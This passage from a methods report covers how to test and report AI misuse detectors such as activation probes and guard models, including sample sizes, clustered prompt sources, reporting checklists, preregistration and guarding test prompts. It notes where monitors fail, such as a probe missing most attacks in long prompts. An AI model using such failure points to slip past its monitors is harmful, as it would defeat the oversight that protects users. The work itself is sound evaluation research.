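Another option is to adjust the sample size partway through the study. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* proposes this for studies that give two medical tests to the same patients. The number of patients needed depends heavily on how often the tests disagree, which is hard to guess before the study but can easily be counted after the first cases. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* develops a version that hides the comparison until the end, so researchers can't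 extend a study just because they dislike the result so far.

### Counting sources as well as prompts

None of these designs helps if all the prompts are of one kind. Google DeepMind's attention probe misses most attacks in long prompts, and testing it on thousands more short attacks would not have revealed this. Ten long attacks would have been enough, because at a miss rate of 88% the probe would miss at least six of them more than 99% of the time.

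For a claim about attacks in general, the sources of the prompts are themselves a sample. If a team tests $m$ prompts from each of $k$ sources and averages the detection rates, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{m}\right)},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true detection rate between sources and $v$ is the average variance of a single result within a source. More prompts per source shrink only the second term. In Fomin's tests on six datasets of harmful prompts, the average detection rate was 73% and $\tau$ was about 21 points. With those values, $v$ is about 0.15, and the formula gives:

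| Sources | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 180 | 9.1 points |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 8.6 points |
| 20 | 9 | 180 | 5.5 points |

Spreading 180 prompts over 20 sources is far better than collecting 6,000 from six. Even with unlimited prompts from each source, a margin of 10 points would take about 20 sources, and a margin of 5 points would take about 70. These figures are rough because six datasets give only a crude estimate of $\tau$ and aren't a random sample of all possible sources.

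Twenty sources may be hard to find, because datasets with different names can contain nearly the same kind of prompt. AdvBench and HarmBench shouldn't count as two fully independent sources, because data from one helped Fomin's probe so much on the other. Similarly, Kaur argues that a human expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial. An independent repeat would need a different tester starting from scratch.

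Even a precise average can poorly predict how well a detector will catch a new kind of attack. If detection rates vary between sources with a standard deviation of 21 points, a detector that averages 73% could easily catch only half of the attacks from a new source. A developer worried about one threat, such as ransomware, would learn more from testing the detector on 138 varied ransomware requests than from its average over every kind of misuse.

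## What detector studies should report

A team that reports a detection rate of 93% may have tested 30 prompts or 3,000, and may have tried one version of its detector or a hundred. Readers need these details to judge the result, and they usually can't work them out if the authors leave them out. The evidence in the earlier sections supports nine reporting rules:

| What to report | What goes wrong without it |
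|---|---|
| Counts as well as percentages, such as 28 of 30 | Readers can't tell how uncertain the result is |
| Exact or Wilson 95% intervals | The normal approximation gives a perfect score no uncertainty at all |
| Where the prompts came from, and which ones share a template or an author | Thirty variations on three requests pass for 30 independent prompts |
| Every layer, threshold and wording tried, with its score | Readers mistake the luckiest of many results for a typical one |
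| A threshold fixed before the test | The false-alarm rate comes out too low |
| The detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate | A detector looks better because it flags more of everything |
| A text-only baseline on the same prompts | A probe gets credit for a difference that word counts can also find |
| Results on a dataset not used in development | A shortcut passes for the ability to detect harm |
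| The word "pilot" in the title or abstract, where it applies | Other people quote a screening result as a measure of accuracy |

Seven of the nine items take almost no extra work. The baseline takes a little more, but a classifier that counts words trains in seconds on the prompts the team already has. Only the unseen dataset takes much work.

If a word-count baseline does as well as an activation probe, the probe may still have learned something more, but the dataset can't show it. The comparison is fair only if the team trains both detectors on the same prompts and sets their thresholds in the same way.

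One workable convention is to call a study a pilot whenever either class has fewer than 100 independent test prompts, the minimum number of cases that medical researchers recommend for testing a prediction model. Any cutoff is arbitrary, but reviewers can enforce a number more easily than a judgement about whether the sample suits the claim.

### Kaur's template and audit

The closest precedent in AI safety is a reporting template that Kaur published in 2026 for tests in which a model produced no harmful output. Its 22 fields include the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related prompts and the strongest claim that the sample supports.

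Kaur also reviewed nine documents that AI developers released with their models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one harm rate in all nine came with an exact numerator and denominator, and no document described how the results were related. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it covers harmful outputs, not misuse detectors.

The only complete figure appears to be Anthropic's for Claude 2, which gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval is 0.3% to 3.1%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't say how many were harmful. If it counted a prompt whenever at least one of the five responses was harmful, the share of harmful responses could be from 0.2% to 1.2%. A detector study that runs each prompt several times has the same problem unless it reports counts for both prompts and runs.

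Developers already have the counts the template requires but not the data for every field, although Kaur says they have it all. One field is how often the same test finds harm in a model known to be harmful, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports this. The template also uses the same symbol, $m$, for the number of responses per prompt and the size of a cluster of related prompts. A team that runs each prompt once could therefore enter $m = 1$ and conclude that its effective sample size equals its full sample size, even if all its prompts come from three prompt templates.

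Kaur also warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact interval formula, which is defined only for whole numbers of independent trials. The better method is to report the ordinary exact interval alongside one from a model that includes the clusters. The effective sample sizes used in this report's examples give only a rough idea of the model-based interval.

### Checklists from medicine

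Medical researchers have had a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic tests since 2003, when a group of researchers and editors published STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) extended it to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, adding or changing 18 items after consulting more than 240 people. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a related checklist for prediction models, with 27 main items.

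Together, the two checklists cover most of the nine rules. STARD-AI requires authors to report a cross-tabulation (a table of test results against true diagnoses, from which readers can calculate every rate), confidence intervals, and whether they fixed each cut-off in advance. They must also describe how any external dataset differs from the development data. TRIPOD+AI covers every step of model building and tuning, and any variation in accuracy between clusters such as hospitals. Neither checklist requires a simple baseline, though one matters more for detectors because vocabulary alone can separate the classes in many prompt datasets.

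Both are standards for reporting, not for quality. Under TRIPOD+AI, for instance, authors who didn't register their study only have to say so.

Authors can also submit an incomplete checklist. One study's authors left nine lines of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* blank, including those for sample size, registration and access to data. Some of that information may appear elsewhere in their paper.

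#### What happened when a journal made STARD compulsory

The journal *Radiology* began requiring reporting checklists in 2016. In *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) scored 39 diagnostic studies the journal published in 2015 and 27 from 2019. The median study reported 18.0 of 29 items before the change and 19.5 after. Earlier evaluations found a similar improvement after the original checklist appeared, averaging 1.4 items according to *STARD 2015*.

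The average hides large differences between items:

| Item | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a measure of precision | 95% | 100% |
| Diagram of how participants moved through the study | 38% | 96% |
| Registration number | 3% | 19% |
| Reason for the sample size | 5% | 11% |
| Cross-tabulation of results | 5% | 11% |

There was no comparison journal, so some of the improvement may reflect a general trend. Three years after the rule came in, only 3 of 27 papers gave a cross-tabulation. Reporting of the diagram may have improved so much because editors can easily check for it. Conferences that want counts from detector studies should probably require the table itself, instead of a form on which authors state that they included it.

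#### Standards for AI developers

AI developers don't yet share a standard like these. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. All three publish results, but Anthropic defines and measures some of the main concepts differently, which makes comparison difficult. Detector studies could be similarly hard to compare if one team calculates its false-alarm rate per conversation and another per request.

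*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites STREAM (ChemBio), a 2025 standard for how developers report chemical and biological evaluations. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes enforcing such rules through a major conference.

### Preregistration and registered reports

Researchers preregister a study by writing down their hypotheses and methods before they collect data, and storing the plan somewhere that records the date. For a detector study, the plan would name the layer, the threshold, the source of the test prompts and the main measure of accuracy.

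Preregistration makes it harder to change the analysis after seeing the results, but a team can still register ten studies and publish one. Registered reports address both problems, because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the outcome. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Authors can add exploratory analyses, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and those need the editor's approval.

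Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible explanation is that registered reports have less selective publication and fewer false positives. The comparison isn't randomised, though, and researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they are less sure of.

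That could explain part of the gap, but the 96% is suspicious by itself. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true and every study had 80% statistical power, only about 80% of the results would be positive. Either psychologists run studies with far more power than the evidence suggests, or many negative results go unpublished.

A smaller study in sport and exercise science found a difference in the same direction. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first hypothesis was supported in 70% of registered reports and 86% of ordinary papers. The 70% is based on only ten registered reports and has a Wilson interval from 40% to 89%. The paper gives a p-value of 0.095, which appears to come from a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives about 0.19. Across all hypotheses the gap was wider (54% against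 79%) and statistically significant, but the 41 hypotheses in the registered reports aren't independent because they came from the same ten papers.

Preregistration without a journal's advance commitment to publish has a weaker record. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a survey of sports science, preregistered studies supported their hypotheses only negligibly less often than others. More than two-thirds of the preregistered studies contained a hypothesis that was missing from the plan, which suggests that a plan does little good unless someone compares it with the paper.

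#### A retracted success story

In 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues that seemed to show how well rigorous methods work. Four laboratories had used preregistration, large samples and open methods to study 16 new findings in social and behavioural science. The paper reported a replication rate of 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some other projects, according to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*.

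The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to its notice, the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the main claim, although the paper said they had, and they had chosen some of them with knowledge of the data. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, reports that she found only a handful of preregistrations for the pilot studies. She also found the paper inconsistent about whether the "original discoveries" were the pilot results or the results of later confirmatory studies.

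This inconsistency affects the 86% replication rate, because an effect that has already held up in a large confirmatory study should replicate more often than one seen only in a pilot, whatever methods the researchers use. The critique that prompted the investigation also objected that the study's design couldn't show that the methods caused the high rate.

The retraction removes what had looked like strong evidence that rigorous methods succeed, though it doesn't show that they fail. Other direct evidence is scarce. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (Dudda, Kormann and colleagues, 2025) covers 105 studies of such measures. Only 15 tested whether results became easier to reproduce or replicate, and most of the others measured something that might help, such as whether researchers shared their data. Only five of the 105 were randomised experiments.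 *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (Center for Open Science, 2021) describes a study in which reviewers rated registered reports above comparison papers on 19 criteria, but that study was also observational, and the Center promotes the format.

The case for the nine rules therefore rests mostly on statistics. It would take testing to find out whether a compulsory checklist would get researchers to report every layer they tried, and the experience at *Radiology* is only mildly encouraging.

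A full registered report may also be too slow for detector teams, because the language model under study could be out of date before the journal finishes its first review. A dated plan for the larger test that follows a pilot takes an afternoon to write and provides some of the same protection.

### Whether to publish the test prompts

Other teams can check a result most easily if they have the original prompts. They can look for mislabelled cases, test their own detectors on the same set and find shortcuts that a detector could exploit. But prompts published on the web can end up in the training data of later models. A guard model trained on the test set may score well on it without being any better at detecting new attacks. Some prompts are also dangerous to release, especially those with working details of a weapon or an attack.

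*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations that includes fields for these conflicts. In those fields, authors explain what they withheld and why, and how they dealt with the risk that some results would go unreported. The format also mentions several technical safeguards.

One safeguard is a canary, a unique string that researchers put in every copy of the dataset. AI developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if developers run the search, and it misses copies of the prompts that leave out the string.

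A team can also make a cryptographic commitment by publishing a hash of its prompt file before the test. The hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different code, so an auditor who later sees the file can confirm that the team didn't swap any prompts after seeing the scores. The team should add random text to the file and hash it as a whole, because an outsider could guess a short prompt that was hashed on its own and check the guess against its code. A commitment doesn't show whether the team prepared five files and mentioned only one.

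A team can provide much of the benefit of sharing its prompts by publishing a table with one row per prompt, giving an identification number, the source, the template, the label and each detector's score. Readers can then calculate intervals, allow for clusters and compare detectors prompt by prompt, which Beyer and colleagues couldn't do for OpenAI's o1. Without the prompts, though, readers can't check whether the labels are correct.

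A team can also publish a random half of its prompts and keep the rest private. If later detectors do much better on the public half, contamination is the likely reason. But with 200 prompts per class in each half and an AUROC near 0.90, the difference in AUROC between the halves has a standard error of about 0.023, so this check would often miss contamination that raises the public-half AUROC by less than about 0.05.

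#### Held-out sets kept by independent bodies

Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets and control access to them. This would limit the spread of dangerous prompts and slow contamination, and the developer wouldn't be evaluating its own detector.

Activation probes are harder to test under this arrangement. A guard model can run on the independent body's computers, but a probe needs activations from the model it monitors, and developers of closed models are unlikely to hand those over. Either the developer runs the test prompts itself, and so sees them, or the testers work inside the company. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation for the audit it proposes, and either could also run a private test set.

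A private test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a team that receives a score for every version it submits can select one that scored well by chance. The independent body should therefore limit the number of submissions and publish how many each team made.

### Software that calculates the intervals

Teams can calculate these statistics with the free Python library presented in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). The library takes a table with one row per test item, calculates Wilson and exact intervals, runs paired tests, corrects for multiple comparisons and estimates the sample size needed to detect a given gap.

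As a demonstration, Chandrahas re-analysed published scores for nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 possible comparisons, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant, though all three would have been if each had been the only comparison. Chandrahas had only total scores, so he couldn't use a paired test.

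An automatic interval is a big improvement on a bare percentage, but it can't account for information the user leaves out. evalci allows for related prompts only if the user identifies the clusters, and it corrects only for the comparisons in the table. It calculates clustered intervals by resampling whole clusters, which is unreliable when a pilot has only three templates to resample.

### A model report for a 30-prompt pilot

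The report below follows all nine rules. The study and its figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Detecting requests for malware from activations: a pilot study |
| Detector | Linear probe on one open language model, reading the average over all tokens at layer 18 |
| Training | 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts |
| Versions tried | 96 (32 layers, three ways of reading the tokens), compared on another 40 prompts per class. AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.95, median 0.83; all 96 in the appendix |
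| Threshold | Fixed before the test, at a level that flagged 2 of the 40 harmless selection prompts (5%) |
| Test prompts | 30 harmful, written by two colleagues, three from each of ten templates; 30 harmless, all separate questions from a security forum |
| Detection rate | 25 of 30 (83%, exact 95% interval 65% to 94%) |
| False-alarm rate | 2 of 30 (7%, 1% to 22%) |
| AUROC | 0.91 (0.83 to 0.99) |
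| Word-count baseline | 21 of 30 detected (70%, 51% to 85%), with 2 of 30 false alarms. The probe alone caught six harmful prompts and the baseline alone caught two |
| Unseen dataset, same threshold | 17 of 30 detected (57%, 37% to 75%), with 5 of 30 false alarms (17%, 6% to 35%) |
| Related prompts | The probe caught all three prompts from seven templates, two of three from two templates, and none from one |
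| Availability | Scores for every prompt and all harmless prompts are public. Harmful prompts are available to auditors, who can check them against a hash published before the test |
| Claim | The signal separates these two classes better than chance and merits a larger test |

The full report gives the fair AUROC, 0.91, whereas a less careful team could have used the same data to announce 0.95, the best of the 96 selection scores. The full report also reveals several other problems.

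In the row on related prompts, results for prompts from the same template were strongly correlated, at roughly 0.55. The 30 harmful prompts therefore provided about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the detection rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 95%.

The probe caught four more harmful prompts than the word-count baseline, but this is weak evidence that it is better. Two equally good detectors would split their eight disagreements 6 to 2 or more unevenly 29% of the time. On the unseen dataset, the detection rate fell by 27 points, or about two standard errors after allowing for the templates. Selection can't explain this drop, because the team chose the layer and threshold before either test. The most likely explanation is distribution shift.

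An abstract could summarize these results honestly in one sentence: "In a pilot with 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts, the probe detected 25 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged two harmless ones, but it detected only 17 of 30 harmful prompts from another dataset and did not clearly outperform word counts."
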